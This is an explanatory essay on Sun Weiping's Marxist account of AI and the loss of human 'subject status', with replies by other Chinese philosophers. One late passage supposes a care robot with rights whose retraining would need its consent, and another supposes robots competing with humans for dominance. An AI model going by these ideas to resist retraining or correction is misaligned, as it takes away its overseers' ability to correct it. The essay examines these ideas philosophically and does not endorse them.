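# Sun Weiping on artificial intelligence and the loss of human subject status

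## Who is Sun Weiping, and what does "subject status" mean?

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese philosopher who studies value, or what makes something good, useful or harmful for someone. In 2017 he published "关于人工智能的价值反思" ("A value reflection on artificial intelligence") in the journal *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究). In it he weighs the benefits of AI against the risk that people become subordinate to intelligent machines, meaning machines or software that do work otherwise requiring human intelligence. People in that position would lose their 主体地位, or "subject status". The term has no everyday English equivalent. It belongs to a Marxist vocabulary in which "subject", "practice" and "alienation" have technical senses, and Sun's worry is hard to explain without these terms.

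Sun wrote on value in general before he wrote on AI. His chapter "Value and Time" appeared in *Values of Our Times* (Li Deshun, 2013), an English-language collection of Chinese work on value. The book listed him at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body in Beijing. By 2022 he was at Shanghai University, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022) gave his address as its Department of Philosophy. In April 2025 the fortnightly newsletter of the university's School of Marxism (*半月志*, 2025) listed him as a professor in that school and announced his article on what drives social development in the "intelligent age".

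His field is fairly young. Wu (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces it to reflection on the Cultural Revolution and to the needs of the reform period that followed. The immediate trigger was a nationwide debate about the standard of truth. The winning side held that practice rather than doctrine is the test of a belief, and practice has been central to the field ever since.

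### Subject and object

Suppose a carpenter wants to make a table. She decides its height and how many people it should seat, draws a plan, picks the boards and saws them. In Chinese Marxist terms, she is the subject (主体), who sets ends, knows and acts. The wood is the object (客体), which she knows and acts on, and the saw is her means.

"Subject" and "object" describe positions in a relation. Li rejects the view, which he traces to Descartes, that humans and nature are two kinds of thing, one the subject and the other the object. If the carpenter cuts her hand and goes to a doctor, she is the object of the doctor's work during the treatment, though she is still the same kind of thing. Subject status is the position of subject in a relation or a society. The carpenter has it in relation to her saw, and the argument about AI concerns whether humans keep it in relation to machines.

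If subject and object are only positions, as this account holds, it is not obvious why a machine could never be the subject. Li's reason is responsibility. He objects to environmental philosophers who treat wildlife as a subject. Animals cannot take on the duty of protecting the environment, he argues, so some people end up claiming to speak for them, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. The same reasoning would keep a machine out of the subject's position however much it decided, but it would not guarantee that people keep that position.

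Subject status is easy to confuse with consciousness, partly because English translations blur the two. The English abstract of Sun's 2022 article uses the phrase "position as a conscious agent", probably to translate "subject status". Li (2014) separates the two in *Value Theory*. He uses "subjectiveness" for a person's mental side and "subjectivity" for the whole person as an actor with a place in society. He says subjectivity cannot be reduced to mind or consciousness.

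Suppose the carpenter takes a job in a furniture factory where a screen shows her which board to pick up, where to put it and how fast to work. She is as conscious as before, and she is still a legal person who can sign a contract, sue the firm and own a house. But she has lost her subject status in that work, because she no longer sets the goal or makes the plan.

Chinese researchers are having a lively debate over whether AI has "subjectivity" (主体性) in the sense of consciousness or moral agency, as Hou Naizhen (2022) reports in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese AI ethics. Liu Yong'an, for instance, argues that present systems are not moral subjects because they lack conscious experience. Subject status in Sun's sense concerns people rather than machines, and people could lose it to a system that nobody believes to be conscious.

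### Practice, objectification and alienation

Practice (实践) is purposeful human activity that changes both the world and the person who acts. A carpenter who turns boards into a table also gets better at judging the grain of wood. In *Capital*, Marx illustrates this purposefulness by comparing an architect with a bee. The bee may build more neatly than a bad architect, but the architect has the building in mind before putting it up. In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, he writes that an animal makes what its own species needs, while people can work to the measure of any species and also build according to laws of beauty. Sun adopts this distinction in "Value and Time", his chapter in Li's *Values of Our Times*. He writes that animals keep to the "measure of matter", while people also have a "measure of human beings", which lets them be dissatisfied with the present and plan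 something else.

Objectification (对象化) means embodying human abilities and purposes in a product. A table, for example, embodies the carpenter's skill and her idea of what makes a good place to eat dinner. Sun says that a tool likewise holds the labour and ideas of earlier generations, and that its makers designed it with a future use in view. There is nothing wrong with objectification, and nobody could make anything without it.

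Alienation (异化) is the process by which something people have made comes to have power over them. Marx's example in the 1844 manuscripts is the wage worker, and the carpenter in her factory is one. The tables she makes belong to the owner, and their sale adds to the capital on which her job depends. She saws on someone else's orders, so the activity isn't hers either. Free, planned making, which Marx regards as the distinctive human activity, becomes only a way to pay the rent. She also faces the owner as an opponent and the other carpenters as competitors. Marx attributed alienation to social arrangements, which people can change, and criticised Hegel for treating objectification and alienation as the same thing. If products were alienating by nature, people could end alienation only by no longer making them.

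In the machinery chapter of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx begins with a technical change in the factory. The tool leaves the worker's hand and becomes part of a mechanism that can drive many tools at once and does not depend on any one person's strength or dexterity. This reverses the direction of control. A carpenter who moved the saw in a workshop has to follow its movements in a factory, feeding it and clearing it. Marx describes the factory as a lifeless mechanism with workers attached to it as living appendages. Much of the knowledge that used to belong to the workers is now in the machine, which their employer owns.

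Marx criticized the *capitalist use* of machinery, not machinery itself. Xiao Feng, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示*, an essay on what *Capital* suggests about the use of AI, regards this criticism as the most important part of Marx's theory. Xiao sees AI as a continuation of earlier machines, extending mental abilities as they extended bodily ones. He also thinks today's fears resemble the old fear of machinery, so he looks for the remedy in institutions. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, a study of AI through *Capital*, describes a paradox: AI greatly raises people's subject status, yet because capital uses it as a weapon of competition, people end up enslaved by things. Liu proposes public ownership as the way out.

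On both readings, a person controls the machine. The factory carpenter has lost her subject status to the owner, and the saw was only the instrument. That seems right for a power loom, which sets the weaver's pace while somebody else chooses the cloth. It is less clearly right for a system that also chooses the cloth, assigns the weaver and grades the result, especially if the owner follows its recommendations too.

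A tool that directs its user troubles Marxists of this kind more than it would trouble most philosophers. A follower of Descartes would say that the carpenter remains a thinking thing whatever instructions appear on her screen. A Kantian would say that she keeps her dignity as a rational being even if an employer wrongs her by ignoring it. Li gives up this sort of guarantee by defining the subject by its position in practice. If people stop setting ends and directing the work, they have no inner core that still makes them its subject. On this view, it is also worse that the thing directing them is made of people's own past labour and purposes, because that is the pattern of alienation.

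In 2013, four years before he discussed the loss of human subject status, Sun still took for granted that the subject controls technology, at least telephones and television. In "Value and Time", he responds to the complaint that such inventions waste more time than they save. He says that new technology is "in people's hands" and that the subject decides whether and how to use it.

### What a value reflection asks

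A value reflection (价值反思) is an examination of what something is worth to people, what harm it may do them and which principles should govern it, whereas a technical assessment determines whether it works. The difference came up at a public round table in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, which the newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报) printed ten days later in *人工智能* (2017). Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, explained why a driverless car has trouble with traffic lights. A camera can mistake other red and green things for the signal. Engineers could instead let the car look up the state of each light online, but then anyone who hacked the site could cause a crash. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science, asked Wei what he proposed to do about the dangers he had seen. Wei answered that researchers still understood them poorly and would therefore keep advancing the technology. He added that while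 the risk was small or controllable, researchers thought mostly about whether something was challenging and feasible.

Wei's traffic-light problem may have an engineering solution. Jiang was asking whether anyone should build the cars before people had thought through the harm, and neither better cameras nor a perfect car would settle that question. Huanqiu (环球网) took up the question of whether AI will rule the world in *人工智能会统治世界吗?*, a popular article from early 2017 that looks to Marx for an answer. It expected self-driving systems to become far more reliable than human drivers, and said that 2.6 million taxi drivers in China and 234,000 in the United States might lose their work as a result.

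Sun Meitang, in another chapter of Li's collection, reports a growing consensus among philosophers of value in China that value exists in the relation between an object and a subject, rather than in the object itself or in people's feelings. Li's example is fire and water, which follow their own natures and are useful or harmful only given the condition of the people who deal with them. Value is still not a matter of opinion on this account, since a flood harms a village whatever the villagers think. But anyone writing a value reflection has to specify whose good they are measuring. Whether driverless taxis are good, for example, can depend on whether the subject is the passenger, the driver, the fleet owner or humankind as a whole. A phrase like "human subject status" can therefore hide a shift between humankind and individuals. Humankind might gain control over its circumstances through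 machines that leave millions of individuals with less control over theirs.

Not every Marxist accepts the theory. Lu Pinyue (2017), in *再论马克思的“价值定义”与马克思主义价值哲学之重建*, argues that Marx criticised, and never held, the definition of value as a thing's relation to human needs. For Lu, the usefulness of things is a topic for science and technology, and philosophers should study value as a relation between people that things carry. In the taxi case, someone holding the consensus view would ask which needs the car meets or frustrates, while Lu would look directly at the relation between the fleet owner and the driver.

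### The setting in 2017

At the start of the year, a Google program called Master won 60 online Go games in a row against leading players. In May AlphaGo, a related and better-known program, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to nil. Go is an old and prestigious game in China, and Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan, observed at the Shanghai round table that the defeat had made many people there anxious about human dignity. Yu himself was fairly calm. He said that human pride had survived Copernicus, Marx and Freud, and that AI could still do rather little.

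Meanwhile, the government was committing itself to the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, dated 8 July 2017, the same day as the round table. Hou counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in the plan, which lists laws and ethical norms among the measures to safeguard AI development. Hou dates the boom in Chinese research on AI ethics to this document.

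Speakers at the round table were already using Marx to think about the risks. Yu applied the theory of alienation to science, saying that people create science as subjects and that it can then become a force against them. A member of the audience asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted in Beijing two days earlier that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. In a reply that Wenhui Bao (2017) printed on 19 July, Yu said that machines have intelligence without consciousness, and that Harari's prediction requires both. This addresses the fear of a rival mind but not Yu's own point about alienation, since science is not conscious either.

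## What does the 2017 article argue?

In the article, Sun grants that AI can take over some repetitive, monotonous and heavy jobs and free people from some poisonous, harmful or dangerous work. Yuan Wei, a Marxist philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, quotes this passage in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* (2021) as an example of what optimists believe. Apart from the article's general theme, this account relies on that passage alone, so it does not attribute particular risks or remedies to Sun.

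Sun's claim is modest. He writes "some" jobs both times, and he picks jobs that hardly anyone would do for their own sake. If a robot replaces a worker who sprays cars in a booth full of solvent fumes, her lungs are safer, and somebody at the plant still decides what colour the cars will be. She never chose the colours, so she loses no say over the work. She may lose her wages, and whether the robot is good for her depends a lot on what she does next. But that is a worry about income, which she would also have if the plant had closed.

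### The argument in steps

It takes several steps to get from a machine that spares people bad jobs to a machine that costs them their subject status. One way to fill them in is this:

1. Intelligent machines can take over some repetitive, heavy or dangerous work. (Sun)
2. Because machines do such work well, people will also give them work that calls for judgement. (Supplied)
3. People who hand over work that calls for judgement also hand over the choice of its ends. (Supplied)
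4. People who do not choose the ends of an activity are not its subjects. (Supplied, from the Marxist concept of the subject)

Conclusion: people are at risk of losing their subject status to intelligent machines. (Sun's theme, in supplied wording)

Yuan notes that AI can replace some kinds of mental labour, so the prediction that people will hand over judgement is plausible. The claim that a subject must choose ends is close to a definition.

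The premises support the conclusion only for the work that people hand over to machines. Someone with no say in her job may still run a household, vote and organise a choir. The conclusion that people are losing their subject status in society as a whole needs a further premise, that machines will take over judgement in most of the activities that matter, including politics.

Most of the argument depends on the remaining claim, that people who hand over judgement also hand over the choice of ends. This claim is hard to assess without knowing what losing subject status would look like.

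### Three meanings, in one hospital

Losing subject status could mean that people can't manage without machines. It could also mean that machines' outputs in effect determine what is done, whoever is officially in charge, or that machines come to count as subjects too. These three readings are this report's analysis and don't come from Sun. His 2022 article describes people as "vassals" and "slaves" of an intelligent social system, which sounds most like the second reading, but that later description can't show what he meant in 2017.

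A hospital might buy a system to help its doctors find lung cancer. The system reads each patient's scan and medical record, estimates the chance of cancer and recommends for or against a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a bit of lung tissue for testing. The doctors have good reason to want it. Yuan notes that medical AI can quickly search a vast literature for material that matches a patient's condition, which no doctor could do between appointments.

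After five years, the hospital could test whether its doctors depend on the system by giving them a few hundred old cases without its recommendations and counting the cancers they miss. If they miss twice as many as doctors did before the system arrived, they have come to depend on it. But this doesn't show who decides which patients have a biopsy. The doctors also depend on the scanner, and nobody thinks the scanner makes the hospital's decisions. Dependence does make a machine harder to stop using, and it gives the supplier some power over the price.

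To find that out, the hospital might start by counting how often the doctors accept a recommendation. Say they accept 98 in 100. This could mean they obey the system, or that they check every scan and find the system is usually right. The hospital can learn more by asking the doctors to write down their own opinion before they see the recommendation, then looking at the cases where the two differ. Even a doctor who always switches to the system's answer may be reasonable, though, if she knows it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

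A better test would use old cases in which the hospital has deliberately made the recommendation wrong and the scan plainly shows the mistake. If the doctors follow the wrong recommendations as readily as the right ones, the scan makes no difference to their decisions. The hospital could then look for the reason. Perhaps a doctor who disagrees has to fill in a ten-minute form, and she has four minutes per patient. Her contract may give her the right to overrule the system, but she hardly has time to use it.

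Doctors can also choose to follow a system. They might compare its record with their own, decide to accept its advice on lung scans, and review that decision every six months. The recommendations would still settle most individual cases, but the doctors would have chosen this arrangement and could end it. They would be directing the work, much as a head of department does when trusting a good colleague. So an argument that the doctors have lost their subject status would need to show both that they follow wrong recommendations and that they have no real way to change the practice.

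Yuan uses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle to argue that AI doesn't understand what it does. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules to produce answers, and they take him for a native speaker. For Yuan, an AI system is in the same position as the man in the room. A doctor who follows on-screen instructions to send patients for biopsies is in much the same position. Yuan says a machine can't engage in human practice because such practice is purposeful, creative and self-aware. By that standard, the doctor's work is barely practice either, although she, unlike the machine, could do more than she does in this job.

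None of this requires anyone to regard the system as a subject. For the machine to count as one, people in the hospital would have to treat it as having its own aims and being answerable for what it does. Evidence of this might be a patient suing the system instead of the hospital, or a rule that lets the system refuse a case. People could also be mistaken in treating it this way, and Yuan would say they were, because on his account a machine has no purposes and no needs from which purposes could come. Li, who ties the subject's position to responsibility, would probably ask whether the system can answer for a missed cancer.

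Even if people rightly recognised the machine as a subject, the doctors wouldn't lose their own position for that reason alone. Hiring a nurse, who is also a subject, doesn't make a doctor less of a subject. The argument would need the extra premise that there is room for only one subject, or that the machine would use its position to subordinate the people around it. But a system with no standing as a subject could still decide every biopsy diagnosis. Control by outputs therefore fits Sun's worry best of the three meanings.

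### Does handing over a task hand over its end?

Somebody chooses blue, the paint robot sprays the car blue, and anyone can see whether it has done so. Diagnosis looks similar at first, because the doctors want to find cancer and ask the system to look for it.

But the system also has to recommend a biopsy or not, and for that it needs a threshold. No scan can show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do a biopsy on a healthy person. Let *r* be that ratio and *p* the chance that the patient has cancer. If an unnecessary biopsy has a cost of 1, doing the biopsy has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and skipping it has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. So a biopsy is the better choice when

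*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

Someone who thinks that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should recommend one only above 10 per cent. A patient with a 7 per cent chance of cancer would get a biopsy under the lower threshold but not the higher one, though both thresholds use the same medical facts.

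Whoever sets the threshold makes a choice about ends, perhaps without noticing. If the doctors set it at 5 per cent and raise it after hearing from patients hurt by needless biopsies, they have handed over a task but still decide the end it serves. If the supplier's engineers set it and the doctors don't know the figure, the doctors have handed over the end as well, but to other people, which puts them in the position of Marx's factory worker.

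A third, more troubling possibility is that the engineers might train the system to imitate decisions that doctors at another hospital made ten years ago. Those doctors may have done few biopsies because they were short of staff. The system would then apply a high threshold that suited their staff shortage, and nobody would have chosen it for the patients it now affects.

Yuan would reply that people can't lose their ends to a machine, because a machine can't have ends. In his view, older AI systems carry out rules that people wrote, and newer ones learn within limits that people set when they designed the algorithm, so both carry out instructions. Even if he is right, the doctors can still lose their ends, because an end can lapse without passing to anyone else, as it does when a hospital follows a threshold that nobody chose. Yuan's point rules out a different worry, that a machine would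 take over the hospital for purposes of its own.

*人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, an article by Wang Shuixing on AI and Marx's idea of human nature, offers a related reassurance that AI can replace people's general labour but can't replace people. The hospital fits this description too, since no doctor there has lost her job and patients still see a human doctor, but people can stop directing their work without being replaced.

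So handing over a task sometimes means handing over its end, but the argument needs a further premise to explain why this would happen often. Yuan's account suggests one, since it holds that practice changes people by teaching them the properties and laws of the things they work on. A doctor who reads thousands of scans learns what disease looks like and how often a worrying shadow turns out to be nothing. If the system reads the scans, she doesn't learn this. In time, the hospital may have no doctor who can tell whether 5 per cent is a sensible threshold. The doctors could still change it, but they would have no good reason to pick one number over another. On this view, people lose their ends gradually, because they lose the experience that helped them set ends well.

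This is a good reason for concern about training young doctors, but it isn't enough to support the argument's conclusion. People often choose ends for work they can't do. An 85-year-old woman who has never seen a lung scan can decide that she would rather spend the spring at home than recovering from surgery. She is the best judge of that, however much practice the system or the doctor has with scans.

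She does need somebody to tell her that going home is an option, what it would probably be like and what she would be giving up. If the screen lists only a biopsy now or a biopsy in three months, and the doctor reads the list aloud, going home may never come up. She is still able to choose an end, but she doesn't have the information she needs to do it.

The missing premise is therefore roughly that when people hand over work that calls for judgement, they will not keep another way to learn what the options are and change what the work is for. If this premise is added, the conclusion follows for the work in question. Otherwise, a hospital could use the system for every scan while doctors and patients still decide what treatment is for.

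Whether the premise is true depends on the place. A hospital makes it false by publishing its threshold, having its young doctors read some scans unaided and giving them time to talk to patients, though this costs money and slows the work. If a hospital has instead cut its staff because the system is so fast, the premise may be true there. For the jobs in Sun's passage it is nearly always false, since the people who run a car plant can decide what colour they want the cars to be without breathing paint fumes.

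## How did Sun develop the argument after 2017?

In 2020 Sun published "人工智能与人的'新异化'" ("Artificial intelligence and people's 'new alienation'") in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学). His English article of June 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, has almost the same title and is probably a translation or reworking of the Chinese one, though he doesn't mention an earlier version in the abstract.

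In the English article, Sun describes the danger using Marx's concept of alienation. Sun writes that AI "splits into its own opposites" and becomes a "new external alien force". The idea of a thing turning into its opposite comes from Hegel and Marx. Here it seems to mean that people build AI to extend their powers, and the same systems then limit what people can do. Sun calls the risk "existing or imminent".

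Sun describes three ways people lose their status as subjects. They become vassals of an intelligent social system, some of them lose their work and their place in society, and robots blur the line between human and machine. The word "alienation" makes these three seem more alike than they are.

### Vassals of a system

Sun describes human beings in general, presumably including some who own machines, as "vassals" and "slaves" of a "high-speed intelligent social system". This differs from Marx's account, in which the factory worker could identify the person who owned the machine.

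Suppose a woman runs a noodle shop and gets most of her orders through a delivery platform. The platform gives her twelve minutes to prepare each order and shows her a clock. It also ranks shops by speed, but she doesn't know this. Her braised beef takes a long time to prepare, so her shop falls in the ranking, and after a bad month she takes the beef off the menu. Sun writes of "overt or covert domination", and here the time limit is overt and the ranking is covert. No one at the platform cares whether she sells beef. The managers might prefer a ranking that put less weight on speed, but they would lose customers to a rival platform that delivers faster.

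Sun ties this domination to the role of intelligent technology as the "basic technical support of the entire society". That role alone can't explain the domination, because water pipes also support the whole of society and don't dominate anyone. The platform is different because it ranks the shops as well as carrying the orders, and the ranking changes what the shopkeeper cooks. So the argument works for technology that sorts people or allocates things among them, which a good deal of AI does.

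The 2022 article extends the argument to larger systems. A hospital that dislikes its diagnostic system can stop using it. The shopkeeper can leave the platform, but her customers will still be on it, and she can't change how a whole city orders its lunch. To do that, she would need other shopkeepers to act with her, and probably a regulator. Humankind could still control the system, in the sense that people acting together could change it, even if hardly anyone in it controls much of their own work.

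A more traditional Marxist would ask who profits from the ranking. If the platform's shareholders do, and could change it quickly at a modest cost, then the shopkeeper is subject to them, and "the system" is a misleading name for their power. Sun's description is more convincing where competition also leaves the owners little choice. But Marx, too, thought that competition drives capitalists, so this isn't entirely new. The new part would be that software makes many of the decisions that pass this pressure on to people, and does so too fast for anyone to argue with them.

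### The digital poor

Sun writes that intelligent systems are "constantly replacing human work" and that the "digital poor" lose the opportunities and values that labour offers. The global economic and social system, which no longer needs them, then excludes them, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd". This exclusion affects only some people.

In the 2017 passage, Sun treated replacing work as a benefit because the passage was about heavy, monotonous and dangerous jobs. The 2022 abstract is not limited to such jobs. It also discusses what happens to workers after they are replaced, which the 2017 passage did not.

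The digital poor are in nearly the opposite position to Marx's worker. The carpenter in the furniture factory is alienated in her work, but she can strike because her employer needs her. The digital poor have no such leverage because no employer needs them, which may well be worse. "Alienation" is also harder to apply to them, since a person who makes nothing has no product that could turn against her. A translator might fit the definition if her own published translations helped to train the system that replaced her. A supermarket cashier replaced by a camera and a set of scales fits it only if the machines count as the product of humankind and she is alienated as one of its members.

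Sun's phrase about the "values offered by labor" suggests that the cashier has lost more than her wage. A government could replace the wage with a monthly payment, but it could not so easily provide colleagues, a skill that other people want, or a reason to be somewhere at eight in the morning. If practice forms people, as Marxists hold, then people who lose their work can also miss out on abilities they would have gained by doing it.

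Still, "empty and absurd" is too strong as a general description. If the cashier now grows vegetables and looks after her grandchildren, she is setting goals and pursuing them, which is practice by the Marxist definition. She may control more of her day than she did at the till. Sun's claim that people are excluded is easier to defend, because gardening won't give her much say in how the economy affects her.

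It is also not obvious how a person could be both excluded by the system and its slave. One answer is that people who lose their jobs are rarely free of the system. The cashier may have to apply for her monthly payment through software that scores her application, and she will probably be less able than the shopkeeper to refuse its terms.

Machines could also take on work that is nothing like the cashier's. Suppose a company reports that an AI model led none of its research projects in February and a quarter of them in August, under human supervision. Leading research presumably includes deciding what to try next, so the report would be good evidence that people will quickly delegate work that calls for judgement.

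It would be much weaker evidence that the researchers are on their way to joining the digital poor. Perhaps people at the company led the same 90 projects in February and August, while the model went from leading none to leading 30. The model's share is then 30 out of 120, and nobody has lost any work. But the company may instead have dismissed a quarter of its researchers and given their projects to the model, which would produce the same share.

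The report would also leave unclear how much control humans have. "Under human supervision" could describe a researcher who questions every experiment before it runs, or one who approves forty reports in one afternoon. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how often supervisors stop or redirect a project, and whether they would notice a bad one.

### What is man?

Sun's remaining worry is that intelligent robots, by resembling people, have blurred the boundary between humans and machines and made "What is man?" a pressing question again. This damages humankind's idea of itself even when nobody takes orders from a robot or loses a job to one.

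Marx also wrote about alienation from human nature, but he meant that the factory carpenter can't exercise her capacity for free, planned making because she has to sell her time. When a robot learns to design tables, she can still plan a table as well as she ever could, but her capacity is no longer special.

That may hurt, but it is doubtful whether it is alienation, since the robot has gained no power over her. The robot's resemblance to people matters more to someone who thinks humans should be in charge *because* only they can reason and plan, since a machine that plans would weaken humans' claim to be in charge. It matters less on Li's account, because being the subject is a position in practice, and people lose nothing to a robot that resembles them until somebody puts it in charge.

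### Evolving together

Sun calls for new theories of alienation, an ideal society and "the evolution of man himself". He wants people to build an "ecological system" in which humans and intelligent machines evolve and grow together, and he doesn't propose to stop building such machines. His goal is human liberty and the free, all-round development of people, a standard Marxist ideal.

Joint evolution could be something quite ordinary. Suppose an old man who speaks only Shanghainese rings his bank, and its voice system recognizes only Mandarin. He could learn a few phrases of Mandarin, the bank's engineers could add Shanghainese to the system, or both could adapt. But Marx complained that factory workers had to adapt to machines. If the bank leaves the system as it is because having customers adapt is cheaper, the old man has adapted to the machine and is worse off. So joint evolution can't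 be a remedy for alienation unless people also have some control over which side adapts.

Sun wants to achieve human liberty, and on the natural reading the machines' growth is a means to it. On that reading, humans can evolve together with machines and remain the sole subject, just as shepherds still decide where the sheep go after thousands of years in which shepherds and sheepdogs have shaped one another.

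This is harder to say if "the evolution of man himself" includes joining people to machines. Sun (2024), in *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会*, an article on the "intelligent society" as a new form of society, lists "human–machine collaboration or human–machine integration" among its basic features, along with digitalisation and virtualisation. The English abstract mentions only "integration". The difference between collaboration and integration matters for subject status. When a doctor collaborates with a diagnostic system, one can ask which of the two decides what the work is for. If an implant supplies half of the doctor's hunches, and she can't tell which half, it isn't clear what she could check the machine's advice against.

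The same article places the intelligent society after hunting and fishing, agricultural and industrial societies. This sequence sorts societies by technology, whereas Marx's better-known sequence of slave, feudal and capitalist societies sorts them by ownership. If the new alienation comes with the technology, public ownership, which Liu proposes as the solution, would not end it. For example, a state-owned delivery platform could also rank noodle shops by speed. Sun's call for an ideal society still leaves room for changes in ownership. He has since kept to similarly broad questions, and his 2025 article is about what drives social development in the intelligent age.

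### Do robots become subjects?

After his earlier work on humans losing their subject status, Sun turned to whether robots might gain it in *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots* (2024). He writes that robots' growing intelligence, and especially their autonomous behaviour, has "directly shaken the sole subject status of human beings". In some fields, he argues, humans and robots already compete, openly or otherwise, for subject status, governance and dominance.

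Whether Sun accepts robots as subjects depends on how we read his verbs. Shaking a position is not the same as ending it. Robots "may demand" new identities and may claim rights that used to belong only to humans, but such demands can be unjustified. Sun goes furthest when he writes that robots "should" also take on responsibilities and obligations that match their identities and rights. A reader who agrees with Li that a subject must be able to bear responsibility might take this as acceptance. But it could also mean that if robots get rights, they should get duties too. The law already gives companies both without assuming that they have minds, though a company has money to pay its fines and people who run it, while a robot that injures a patient may have neither.

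Sun therefore leaves the question open, at least in the abstract, and asks for "critical and revolutionary theoretical innovation" to settle it. He also wants philosophers to re-examine their existing positions and methods. This is much less confident than *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject*, which holds that people will always be able to keep subject status.

Sun does claim that humans and robots have begun competing for dominance. Robots could become subjects without humans losing anything except their status as the sole subjects, but two parties can't both dominate the same field. If Sun is right that this competition has begun, he has a reason to think that a gain for robots could be a loss for people. But a competition for dominance seems to need two sides that each want something, and one question for the new theory is whether robots want anything. If they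 don't, the competition may be between the people who own robots and everyone else.

Sun's subject broadened considerably, from jobs in the 2017 passage to a whole society, the people it leaves out and human nature by 2022. In the 2024 abstract on robots, he doesn't mention alienation or the digital poor. He now treats the machine as a possible holder of rights, whereas he had earlier treated it as a product with too much power.

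That change makes joint evolution harder to reconcile with human control. Suppose a care robot insists on giving an old woman her pills at seven, but she would rather sleep until nine. If the robot is a product, her family can have it retrained, and people remain in charge of the joint evolution. If the robot has its own identity and a right to keep it, the family needs its consent or a good reason to retrain it without consent. Humans and robots could still evolve together, and the old woman could still be a subject, but humans would no longer be the only subjects.

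It is also hard to reconcile with the theory of alienation. In that theory, the alien power is people's own labour and purposes in another form, so they are entitled to take it back. Parents also put a lot of labour and purpose into a son, but that doesn't entitle them to run his life once he is grown.

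## How have other Chinese philosophers answered?

Wang Shuixing, a Marxist philosopher at Jiangxi Normal University, has replied directly to Sun's 2020 article on "new alienation", but not to the 2017 one. Yuan cites the 2017 article, but only for the benefits of AI. The other philosophers discussed here seem to be working on the same question rather than answering Sun.

Hou's survey of Chinese AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021 doesn't list Sun's 2017 article. This is weak evidence of neglect, since Hou selected notable topics and didn't try to cover the whole field. The question got plenty of attention. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) reviewed 262 articles from Chinese journals and counted 88 discussions of threats to human agency, behind only privacy (99) and equality (95). Zhu's category is broader than Sun's worry and includes whether someone can marry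 an AI. Sun also wrote early. Zhu's search for "AI ethics" covered 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles, only three of them from before 2019, though it may have missed articles that use the word "value" instead of "ethics".

In his reply, Wang Shuixing lists "new alienation" among doomsday ideas, along with the singularity and Harari's "useless class". He holds that AI is a "new confirmation" of human essence, because people prove and enlarge their own powers by building it. He calls the alienation Sun describes only an "interlude" in the advance of history. He reasons that people who can invent a technology can also invent institutions to govern it.

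Wang Shuixing partly agrees with Sun, accepting that the capitalist use of AI alienates people and that AI won't end this by itself. AI can confirm human powers and still alienate people. Wang quotes Marx's remark that industry is an open book of human powers, but in the same passage Marx says that people meet those powers in an alienated form. A power loom demonstrates human ingenuity and also wears out the weaver. Wang's reply to Sun therefore depends on whether institutions catch up, and how soon. Reform can come too late for some workers. A child who started in an English cotton mill in 1810 was an adult by the time Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833.

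### Machines that cannot practise

Yuan thinks that people who fear AI's rule tacitly assume that AI is a kind of person who outdoes existing people at everything. He argues that AI isn't a person, because it lacks the purpose, creativity and self-awareness that practice requires. People invented trains and electric lights, which nature would never have produced, but he says a program can't go beyond its algorithm. AlphaGo didn't know it was playing Go when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

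Yuan also denies that "deep learning" is learning, since a network used outside its usual setting needs a new algorithm. He concludes that AI is "machine 2.0", an objectification of human powers, and can't rule anyone.

The claim about creativity has held up least well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a famous open problem about the limits of computation, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this the same month in *The Mathocalypse*. One consequence concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible result, and the proof implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. According to Aaronson, the complexity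 theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Yuan wrote that AI can't invent anything new and can't use a method that its algorithm doesn't allow. The proof refutes the first claim. Nothing could count against the second, because a program's algorithm must have allowed whatever the program produces. By the same standard, a mathematician would be creative only if she did something that her brain didn't allow. Yuan could instead argue from purpose, and say that mathematicians posed the conjecture and cared about the answer, while the system only found the proof. This defence is better because it rests on the choice of ends rather than on creativity, as the argument about subject status requires.

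Even if Yuan is right about purpose and self-awareness, people could still lose control to something that has neither. An electricity company might let software choose which districts to cut off in a heatwave, because the engineers would need ten minutes to decide and the grid would fail in two seconds. If the software spares the districts with the most expensive equipment, that becomes the city's priority for the afternoon, even if every engineer would rather have spared the districts with the most old people.

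Yuan's own account of capitalism contains a similar case. He says AI in capitalist hands becomes a force that exploits and enslaves workers, and he quotes Marx on "dead labour" dominating the living. He would presumably reply that the capitalist rules, using the machine only as a means. That answer works as long as someone behind the machine understands what it does and could change it.

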